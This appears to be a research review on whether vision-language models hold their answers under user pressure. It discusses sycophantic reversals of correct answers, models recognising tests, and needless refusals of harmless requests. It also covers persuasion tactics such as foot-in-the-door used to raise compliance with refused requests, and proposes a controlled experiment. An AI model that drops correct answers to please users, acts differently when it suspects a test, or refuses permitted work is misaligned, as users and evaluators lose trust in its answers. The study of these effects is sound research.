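Models reversed their verdicts far more often when the objection was firm. With a milder, suggestive follow-up, three of the four models tested never reversed, and the fourth reversed 1.5% of its verdicts. With the firm version, the same four reversed between 6% and 41%. The mild version covered only 130 images, but the sample is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Models also seldom reversed their verdicts when the image made the answer obvious. On 100 everyday photographs with no moral content, Qwen2-VL 7B reversed 6% of its verdicts and GPT-4o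 1%.

A defence that Rabby and colleagues tested gives a rough estimate of $e$. When the user objects, the system discards the conversation, asks the model about five views of the image, such as a slightly cropped or rotated copy, and takes the majority verdict. With this defence, InternVL3.5 38B changed its first verdict on 7.0% of the Moralise images, compared with 65.6% when it could read the objection. The odds of keeping a verdict were about 25 times lower when the model could read the conversation, which puts $u$ about 3.2 above $s$ in log-odds. A majority of five varies less than a single reply, so this somewhat overstates the gap. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the rates were 3.8% with the defence and 6.2% without it, so more than half of its reversals could be ordinary instability.

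### Resistance and the early visual cortex

A model might give way because it represents the image only vaguely. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, tested a version of this idea on 12 small and medium-sized open models. V1 to V3 are the first areas of the human cortex to process visual input, and they respond to basic features such as edges and their positions. The researchers reasoned that a model whose visual encoder captures the same features has firmer evidence against a false claim.

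To measure the match, they used brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. For each model, they fitted a regression that predicts activity at each point in the visual cortex from the encoder's output, then correlated its predictions with the measured activity for photographs left out of the fitting. In the early visual areas, the average correlation ranged from .27 to .36 across the models.

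They also presented each model with 6,400 false claims about photographs, such as that a clearly visible dog wasn't there. The model had to agree or disagree. If it disagreed, they sent a second, more forceful message. By the end, SmolVLM 500M had agreed with 3.7% of the claims and PaliGemma2 10B with 99.5%.

Models with a closer match to the early visual cortex tended to agree less often ($r$ = −0.44, 95% confidence interval −0.74 to −0.03). The evidence is weak, because the match accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between models and a second test of the same correlation was not significant ($p$ = .071). Without PaliGemma2, the correlation weakens to −0.33. The strongest result was a correlation of −0.60 for claims that a visible object was absent. It was the only one of 30 comparisons with a $p$-value below .05, and it isn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.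 Good vision isn't enough to keep a model from agreeing, since two LFM models matched the brain about as well as the rest and still agreed with 96.5% of the claims.

The second message is a better test of consistency than the correlation, because the model has just disagreed with the claim, whereas in the first turn it has no earlier statement to defend. Among the claims a model had rejected, the share it later accepted ranged from 0.7% for Qwen2.5-VL 3B to 97.3% for PaliGemma2, with an average of 55.4%. Nine of the 12 models were more likely to accept the second message, after rejecting the first, than they had been to accept the first. In Qwen2-VL 2B, the rate rose from 13.4% to 69.0%. Even if models had no tendency to stand by their answers, we would expect the rate to fall, because only claims the model has already resisted reach the second turn. The second message was more forceful,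 which probably accounts for much of the rise, but having said "disagree" did little to keep these models from accepting the claim.

Shah and colleagues also ranked 65 persuasion tactics, and one labelled "consistency attack" came ninth. It had 72.9% agreement, compared with 86.5% for invented statistics and 40.0% for extreme pressure. A weak suggestion reached 74.4%, although mild suggestions had almost no effect on moral judgements. This may be partly because the tactic rates include agreement in the first turn, before the model had taken any position.

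A serious weakness of this test is that all its claims were false, so a model that printed "disagree" every time would look perfectly resistant. SmolVLM 500M came close to doing so, agreeing with 0.03% of the first messages. Three other models agreed with exactly 80.7% of the first messages, which is an odd coincidence if each was judging the photographs. Mixing in true claims would have shown which models were responding to the content.

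### Text that contradicts the image

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* by using multiple-choice questions. Their test set, ConText-VQA, has 920 questions about photographs that all 11 models answered correctly at first. The user then argued for the most tempting wrong option in one of four ways: bare insistence, an argument that misread details of the image, a claim of expertise, or emotional language. If the model kept its answer, the user tried again, up to four times. Each message included the whole conversation so far, with the model's own replies.

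The table shows the share of correct answers that eight of the models kept.

| Model | After insistence (%) | After argument (%) | After claimed expertise (%) | After emotional language (%) | Average, one round (%) | Average, four rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 84.6 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.6 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 64.7 | 50.1 |
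| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 | 64.4 | 56.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 75.0 | 43.4 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 20.8 | 19.2 | 25.6 | 55.6 | 30.3 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 12.0 |

A single message overturned almost half of the correct answers, averaged over all 11 models. In these cases, the photograph still supported the original answer and the model had already given it, so $u$ exceeded $e$ and $s$ combined.

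How firmly a model stands by its answers seems to vary from test to test. In Shah and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL 3B was the firmest of the 12 models after initially rejecting a claim, but here it lost about 70% of its correct answers after a single message. Both tests use false claims about ordinary photographs, although the model prints "agree" or "disagree" in one and picks an option in the other. Similarly, GPT-4o mini reversed only 3.1% of its moral verdicts on Moralise but lost 84% of its answers here.

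GPT-4o gave way to insistence far more often than to argument, which is hard to explain as persuasion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that commercial models are strongly trained to follow instructions. The insistent message stated what the answer should be, and the model could reply only with an option, so it may have treated the message as an instruction. Adding a reminder to check the image raised GPT-4o mini's resistance to insistence from 16.9% to 33.2%, but raised its resistance to each of the other three strategies by only about 4 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't fit this explanation, because argument moved it much more than insistence did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high scores may overstate its resistance, since it wrote the misleading messages.

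Later rounds had less effect than the first. GPT-4o kept 95% of the answers that it hadn't changed after the first message. Repeating an answer might have made the model more committed to it, but the answers that were easiest to change had also dropped out by then, because the researchers stopped pressing once the model switched.

Repeating its answer does not seem to have made InternVL3 8B more confident in it. Among the questions on which the model held out, the share where it put more than 99% probability on the correct option fell from 84.9% before the first message to 38.8% after the fourth. By then its own answer appeared in the transcript several times. Both a drive for consistency and a tendency to continue the pattern of earlier replies should have raised its confidence, but the user's messages evidently outweighed them.

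### What MMPersuade measured

*MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests a subtler form of influence than flat contradiction. A persuader uses Cialdini's principles over a whole conversation, with and without images. The 450 scenarios fall equally into three kinds. In commercial scenarios, the persuader tries to sell something. Subjective scenarios concern matters such as health habits or political views. In adversarial scenarios, the persuader tries to make the model believe something false. Generative models produced 62,160 images and 4,756 videos for the scenarios, including advertisements, memes and news clips.

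Six models played the person being persuaded: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. In one commercial scenario, the model plays Tom, who prefers Starbucks but whose friend wants him to buy coffee from a local café. Commercial and subjective conversations last six turns, and adversarial ones last ten. The persuader's messages come from a prepared set and don't adapt to the replies, which makes the conditions easier to compare.

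Each conversation took place in three conditions. The persuader sent text alone, text with a caption describing an image, or text with the image itself. In the published café example, the model agreed to go to the café only when it received the image.

After each turn, GPT-4o rated the model's agreement from 1 (completely opposed) to 5 (completely supportive), and a rating of 4 or more counted as persuaded. Qiu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options. In one set of commercial conversations, about 81% ended in persuasion by either measure. On average, the new option became the more probable one after 2.8 turns, slightly before the model expressed agreement, which took 3.2 turns.

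The main score rewards persuasion that is both early and strong. If the model is first persuaded at turn $T$, with strength $P$ between 0 and 1, the conversation scores

$$\text{PDCG} = \frac{P}{T},$$

and it scores 0 if persuasion never happens. Full agreement at the first turn scores 1, and an agreement rating of 4 out of 5 at the second turn scores 0.4. A variant divides by $\log_2(T+1)$, which penalises late persuasion less.

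Images made persuasion more effective for all six models in all three kinds of scenario. Averaged over the models, the commercial score rose from 0.18 with text to 0.25 with captions describing the images and 0.32 with the images themselves. The adversarial score rose from 0.09 to 0.13 to 0.22. Captions therefore produced about half of the gain in commercial scenarios but only a third in adversarial ones. The researchers also rewrote the text to go with each image, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the images.

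No model was the most persuadable in every type of scenario. With images, the two GPT models had the highest commercial scores (0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for GPT-4.1) and the lowest adversarial scores (0.14 and 0.19). Llama 4 Maverick had the highest adversarial score, at 0.33. The adversarial scenarios are closer to a test of consistency, because they begin only if the model already holds the correct belief. Adversarial scores measure probabilities, while commercial scores measure agreement, so the two aren't directly comparable.

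To study resistance, Qiu and colleagues added a sentence to the role description giving the character a 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of favouring the original option. A stronger stated preference made persuasion harder. As the preference rose from 30% to 90%, the six-model average under the log version of the score fell from 0.26 to 0.16 with text and from 0.41 to 0.31 with images. The researchers conclude that images reduce the effect of a prior preference. This holds for the proportional drop, which was 39% with text and 25% with images, but both scores fell by 0.10. Images did not reduce the effect for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score with images fell by two thirds.

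This is also weaker evidence about commitment than it may appear, because the preference came from the researchers' description of the character and not from anything the model had said. A model that keeps to it may only be following the instructions for the role.

The role had a large effect on the results. Images raised GPT-4o's commercial score by 0.15 over text when it played a character, but lowered it by 0.01 when it acted as an assistant bound by the user's stated preference. With the same change of role, Llama 4 Maverick's gain from images shrank from 0.09 to almost nothing, though Gemini 2.5 Pro kept most of its gain. People in stories about persuasion often change their minds, and a model playing Tom may be continuing such a story. Models normally act as assistants when they receive requests they might refuse, so the results for characters may not apply to refusals.

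The next table gives average agreement scores by principle, from 1 to 5. There were no scarcity results for subjective scenarios.

| Principle | Commercial, text | Commercial, caption | Commercial, image | Subjective, text | Subjective, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 3.65 | 4.04 | 4.48 | 3.64 | 4.10 |
| Consistency | 3.20 | 3.47 | 3.74 | 3.39 | 3.93 |
| Liking | 3.03 | 3.43 | 3.76 | 3.22 | 3.83 |
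| Scarcity | 2.95 | 3.46 | 3.73 | – | – |
| Social proof | 2.89 | 3.29 | 3.58 | 2.98 | 3.73 |
| Authority | 2.85 | 3.15 | 3.50 | 2.94 | 3.67 |

In commercial scenarios, reciprocity scored highest and consistency second on all six models, averaged over the three conditions. This suggests that the name of a tactic helps predict the outcome, at least for agreement. The model still mattered more than the principle. Reciprocity averaged 4.57 on GPT-4o and 2.83 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gap is wider than the one between the highest- and lowest-scoring principles on either model.

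These scores have two problems. Qiu and colleagues describe them as agreement at the moment of persuasion, but their definition requires agreement at that moment to be at least 4, so the averages must include conversations in which persuasion failed. The persuader also mixed principles within each conversation, so a reciprocity message at turn three may benefit from an appeal to authority at turn two.

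Adversarial scenarios used Aristotle's three kinds of appeal (credibility, logic and emotion) instead of Cialdini's principles. With text, all three did about equally well, at average probabilities near 0.08. Images raised the average to 0.125 for credibility and 0.116 for logic but left it at 0.078 for emotion. A fabricated image that looks like evidence seems to help a false claim more than an emotional image does.

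In 2026 the researchers revised the paper under the title *Seeing is Believing?*. PulseAugur's *New research probes VLM susceptibility to visual persuasion and influence*, an automated news summary, lists it as the second version of the paper, by the same seven people. The revision measures persuasion through function calls, the commands a model uses to act in software, so the outcome is closer to what the model does than to what it says. This is an improvement because door-in-the-face is more reliable at getting people to agree to a request than at getting them to pay.

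The revised abstract still reports that images outperform text, but it no longer names reciprocity and consistency as the strongest principles. *Seeing is Believing?* reports that a strategy's effect varies with the context and the model. More capable models resist ordinary persuasion better but are more vulnerable to adversarial images, which the paper attributes to images getting past safety defences that respond to text. This agrees with the *MMAligner* results on unsafe images. The variation between contexts and models also brings the paper closer to the third view.

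### Comparing the rankings of the principles

If the principles describe something general about models, those that work best in MMPersuade should also work best against refusals. The 2026 Wharton experiment covers the same six principles, plus unity. The table compares its ranking of the principles with the commercial ranking in MMPersuade's first version.

| Principle | Wharton, rise in compliance | MMPersuade, text | MMPersuade, images |
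|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment and consistency | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Social proof | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Authority | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Scarcity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | Joint 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Reciprocity | Joint 5 | 1 | 1 |

The rank correlation between the Wharton and MMPersuade rankings of the principles is about −0.32 for text and −0.58 for images, where 1 means the two orders are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If we take these correlations at face value, the principles that work best for selling coffee tend to work worst against refusals.

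Six principles are too few to support that conclusion. Two random orders of six would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.58 about a quarter of the time, and a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.89 to be statistically significant. The correlations are also fragile. With images, consistency comes third because it scored 3.743 against 3.764 for liking. If those two swapped places, the image order would match the text order and the correlation would return to −0.32. If reciprocity is left out, the correlation for text is about 0.1.

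The two experiments also measured different things. In the Wharton study, a model could refuse to help with a regulated substance. The characters in MMPersuade could decline requests such as changing coffee shops, which safety training does not discourage. Reciprocity has an obvious advantage in a shop because a customer offered something in return has an ordinary reason to accept. A model asked for restricted information gains nothing from the user's favour.

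The procedures differ even more for consistency. In the Wharton conversation, the model had apparently already granted an easier request. MMPersuade's persuader made no small request first and only appealed to consistency in a message, for example by linking the new choice to the character's existing values, so MMPersuade does not test foot-in-the-door. Consistency ranked high in both studies, which is encouraging for the principle, but they may have measured largely different things under that name. Geng and colleagues also relied on appeals within a message and, like MMPersuade, found reciprocity strongest. Such appeals may therefore favour reciprocity, while actual earlier exchanges may favour commitment.

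### Consistent with themselves or with the last speaker

On the present evidence, most of these models agree more with the last speaker than with their own earlier answers. ConText-VQA supports this best, because one message changed about half of the models' answers even though those answers were correct and the photograph still supported them. The moral judgements are weaker evidence than their reversal rates suggest, since several models drifted towards one verdict regardless of what the user wanted.

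Gemini 2.5 Pro was one exception. It kept 79% of its correct answers through four rounds of pressure and reversed fewer than 7% of its moral verdicts on either set of images. The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may change their answers less often.

A model that drops an answer when the user objects could still show a commitment effect when nobody objects. In an escalation, the user doesn't dispute the model's earlier help, so $u$ no longer works against $s$, and even a weak pull towards consistency could matter. None of these studies measured refusals or showed how large that pull is.

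Models that stick to their answers in other tests are predicted to show the largest foot-in-the-door effect. Testing this requires a stable ranking of models by how firmly they hold their answers. No such ranking exists yet, because Qwen2.5-VL 3B is among the firmest models in one test and among the weakest in another.

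## An experiment that could separate the three views

An experiment could separate the three views by varying who wrote the earlier answer, what it was about and whether the model granted the request, while keeping the image and the target request the same. None of the experiments so far does this, and doing it wouldn't require harmful requests.

Hedged opinions would work well as test requests. Suppose a photograph shows aircraft from several airlines, and the user asks which airline the model thinks treats its passengers worst. Some models name one, and others decline because they would be guessing. Compliance is also easy to judge. Jordan's two judges agreed at least 96.8% of the time on whether a model had complied with an opinion request, compared with 85.0% to 94.1% for requests from public test sets. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test set for needless refusals by vision-language models, could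 supply other kinds of request. It also covers how stable such replies are when the image changes slightly.

Borderline requests are hard to write from a description. When Jordan gave a model written instructions, only 10% of the requests it wrote were ones that Opus 5 sometimes refused. Showing the model real examples of refused and answered requests raised this to 70%. Researchers should screen the requests on models from several developers, then measure compliance with the direct requests again in the experiment itself. Compliance with the borderline requests Jordan took from public test sets was 42.3% during screening but 23.1% when the same models received them again.

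### Six conditions, with an image and with a caption

In the first condition, the user makes the direct request and nothing comes before it.

In the second, the model first complies with a small related request, such as saying which airline has the best-looking planes. The request should be for an opinion, because neutral factual questions lowered compliance on all of Jordan's models. It should also be one that nearly every model complies with, since otherwise the transcript account would predict a rise in compliance too.

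The third condition replaces this with an equally easy opinion on an unrelated subject, such as kitchen colours. Jordan's design had no opening of this kind.

The fourth condition reuses the model's answer from the second word for word but attributes it to another assistant. Wang and Koch (2026) show in *Beyond Sycophancy* that attribution can matter a great deal. They took positions on moral dilemmas that a model had not favoured and presented each as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then preferred the planted position in 91% of cases when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. In five newer models, the gap between attributing the position to the model itself and to another AI was only 5 to 27 points. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect. On average,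 seven models changed their answers 7.1 points more often when a counterargument was labelled as their own earlier work than when it was anonymous.

The attribution should go in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Every condition would include a sentence saying who wrote any earlier replies, and only the name would change. If only one condition had this sentence, the added text could itself change how often the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the blank-image experiments, found that merely telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to the text of the request raised its refusal rate by 10 points. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a safety instruction led Qwen3-VL to refuse up to 43.7% of harmless questions about images.

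In the fifth condition, the user includes the content of the saved answer as background in the same message as the target request, so the model gets the same information without an earlier exchange. In the sixth, the user first asks for something larger that the model is likely to refuse, such as a ranking of every airline presented as fact, and then makes the target request.

Each condition would have one version with the photograph and another with a written description of it, much as Liu and colleagues paired image and text versions of their conversations. The version with the description also needs a blank image the same size as the photograph, since attaching any image can change refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL 8B refused 54% of borderline but harmless requests without an image, 73% with a small blank image and 86% with a large one. Adding the same number of tokens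 as text did not raise refusals.

### What each view predicts

The table gives the predicted change from the direct request. The predictions for the transcript view again assume that earlier turns serve only as evidence about the conversation.

| Condition | If models respond as people do | If models continue the transcript | If the tactic's name predicts little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
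| Related small request granted | Compliance rises | Almost no change | Rises in some models and falls in others |
| Unrelated small request granted | A smaller rise | Almost no change | No common direction |
| Same answer, attributed to another assistant | Little or no rise | Same as after the model's own answer | The effect of the label differs between models |
| Same information, no exchange | Little or no rise | Almost no change | No common direction |
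| Related larger request refused | Compliance rises | Compliance falls | Rises in some families and falls in others |
| Any of these, with a caption instead of the photograph | Same order of conditions | Same order of conditions | The order may change with the model |

If the model complies more often after the related small request, that would favour the human account, but the transcript view could also explain it, because the first answer showed an assistant willing to give opinions. The fourth condition tests this explanation. If the increase persists when the first answer is attributed to another assistant, it doesn't depend on the model having made a commitment. If it also persists when the user supplies the information, the related material may be enough to produce it.

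The view in the last column is hard to refute one row at a time because it is compatible with almost any result on a single model. It mainly predicts that a tactic's effects in one group of models will be a poor guide to its effects in another.

### How many requests the experiment needs

The effect of a condition is the average difference from the direct request, with each item compared only with itself. If $p_{i,c}$ is the rate at which a model grants item $i$ in condition $c$, and $p_{i,0}$ is the rate for the direct request in the same format, the effect over $n$ items is

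$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{i,c}-p_{i,0}).$$

Two things make this estimate uncertain. A model's reply to the same conversation varies by chance, and the tactic's true effect differs from item to item. With $K$ conversations per item in each condition, the squared standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\omega^2+\sigma^2/K}{n},$$

where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the true effect across items and $\sigma^2$ is the combined chance variation in the two conditions. More repetitions reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

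In Jordan's data for Opus 5, $\omega$ was 31.2 percentage points. With 60 items, going from one repetition to ten narrowed the 95% confidence interval only from ±12.9 points to ±8.6. With ten repetitions, going from 10 items to 60 narrowed it from ±19.4 to ±8.7. Repetition tends to help more in tests of ability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, chance variation in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions.

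Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect an effect of size $\delta$. Adapted to two conditions on one model, it is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2(\omega^2+\sigma^2/K)}{\delta^2}.$$

The two $z$ values set the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a real effect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.96 and 0.84. Take $\delta$ as 10 points, which is within the human range for door-in-the-face, and $K$ as 5. Jordan's interval widths imply that $\sigma^2$ is about 0.17, so

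$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(0.312^2+0.17/5)}{0.10^2} \approx 103.$$

With one repetition the answer is 210 items, with ten it is 90, and even unlimited repetitions would leave a need for 77.

The full experiment compares five conditions with the direct request in each of two formats, for a total of ten comparisons per model. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among them raises the requirement to 175 items. Running each item five times in all 12 combinations of condition and format takes 10,500 conversations per model. Testing whether a tactic works differently with a photograph than with a caption could take about twice as many items, because the effect in each format is uncertain.

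These figures assume that the items are independent, so each should have its own photograph. Miller found that allowing for related questions could make standard errors three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the errors reported in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. When a model's results in two conditions are linked, *evalci* (2026), a free statistics library, can estimate the required number of items by simulation.

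The items should also use many wordings of each tactic. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) argues that testing one form of each request hides how much refusals depend on form. The 2026 Wharton experiment had this problem. Spreading the wordings across items would avoid it without adding conversations.

### How to score the predictions

Before data collection from the test models begins, supporters of the human and transcript views would record which condition in each pair they expect to have higher compliance, or that they expect the two rates to be within five points of each other. Six conditions make 15 pairs, and a view's score is the share of its predictions that are correct.

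The six must include the direct request. Without it, the ranking could be the same on every model even if a tactic raised compliance on some models and lowered it on others, as door-in-the-face did in Jordan's experiment.

The experiment can also support a prediction of no difference. If a tactic does almost nothing on any item, $\omega$ is small and the estimate is more precise. For Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two models on which door-in-the-face had no clear effect, $\omega$ was 7.0 points. At that value, with the same chance variation, 175 items would give an interval of about ±2.9 points. A view that predicts no difference should get credit only if the whole interval lies within five points of zero.

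A separate test would show whether a tactic's name helps to predict results on new models. Researchers would measure the average effect of each condition on one group of models, publish the resulting ranking and forecasts, and then test models from other families. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar but easier, because they made predictions within a single model. They fitted a statistical model to how Gemma changed its answers to factual questions, and it also closely predicted how Gemma changed its answers to mathematics problems.

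The forecasts need a simple competitor that doesn't know which tactic the user tried. It would know only the new model's family and its direct-request rate, and would predict the average change seen in earlier models of that family with similar rates. For a new family, it would use the average across all earlier models with similar rates. If $p$ is an observed compliance rate, $\hat p$ the forecast based on the tactic and $\tilde p$ the competitor's forecast, the gain from knowing the tactic is

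$$S = 1-\frac{\sum(p-\hat p)^2}{\sum(p-\tilde p)^2}.$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 or less means the tactic's name added nothing, as the third view predicts.

This competitor can predict poorly, so the forecasts should also beat a prediction of no change. Jordan's other four Claude models gained 23.2 points on average from door-in-the-face. Applying that gain to Haiku 4.5 would have predicted 53.0% compliance, but the actual figure was 13.8%. Predicting no change would have missed by only 16 points. Adding conversations can't make up for having few models, because the support for a claim about models in general depends on how many families the researchers test.

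### What could spoil the test

An unreliable judge model could hide a real effect. If a judge detects a share $s$ of the compliant replies and wrongly labels a share $f$ of the others as compliant, the measured effect is $(s-f)$ times the true one. A judge that misses 40% of compliant replies and makes no other errors would shrink a 10-point effect to 6 points.

Errors this large are realistic. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judge models label the same 900 replies using the same instructions, and the compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 replies, Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance label and marked most of the compliant replies as evasive. It still agreed with a stronger judge 78.0% of the time because most of the replies were clear refusals. A judge can therefore have fairly high overall agreement and still be useless for measuring compliance.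 Publishing the number of replies given each label would reveal this problem without any extra labelling.

Using several judges helps only if each is competent. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three open models were unanimous on only about 22% of replies across 15 test sets. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of earlier work, credible studies use judges from several developers, require a consensus and report how reliably the judges agree.

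A simple question also makes judging easier. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds judges less reliable on subjective criteria, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports better agreement on borderline replies with two labels than with three. For the airline request, the judge only has to decide whether the reply chooses an airline. Human readers should still check replies from every condition, because judges that err more often in one condition could create a false effect. In Jordan's test on public requests, the judges disagreed on 18.3% of replies to direct requests and 11.1% of replies in longer conversations.

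Commercial models can change while an experiment is running, so Zhang and colleagues collected all the conditions in each comparison in a single job. Researchers should also use fixed model versions where developers offer them, mix the conditions in random order, and include open models that others can rerun later. Measuring the direct request at the start and end would reveal drift, since the two rates should match if the model has not changed.

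Provider filters are a separate problem because they can stop a request before the model replies. On Jordan's 7,664 screening prompts, a filter stopped 794 requests to Opus 5, while the model itself refused 790. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts such blocks as refusals in its main scoring method. An experiment on earlier turns should record them separately, using the error codes that providers return, and avoid items that trigger a filter during screening. If blocks are still more common in one condition, dropping the blocked conversations would bias the comparison, so the researchers should report the result with and without them.

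A model might also recognise the experiment and behave differently without mentioning it in its reply. New items would reduce the risk that the model had seen the test in training, and reusing its real answers would make the transcripts more natural. The researchers could also show the model each transcript in a separate conversation and ask whether it looks like a test. If the effect appears only in transcripts the model flags as tests, it may not occur in ordinary use.
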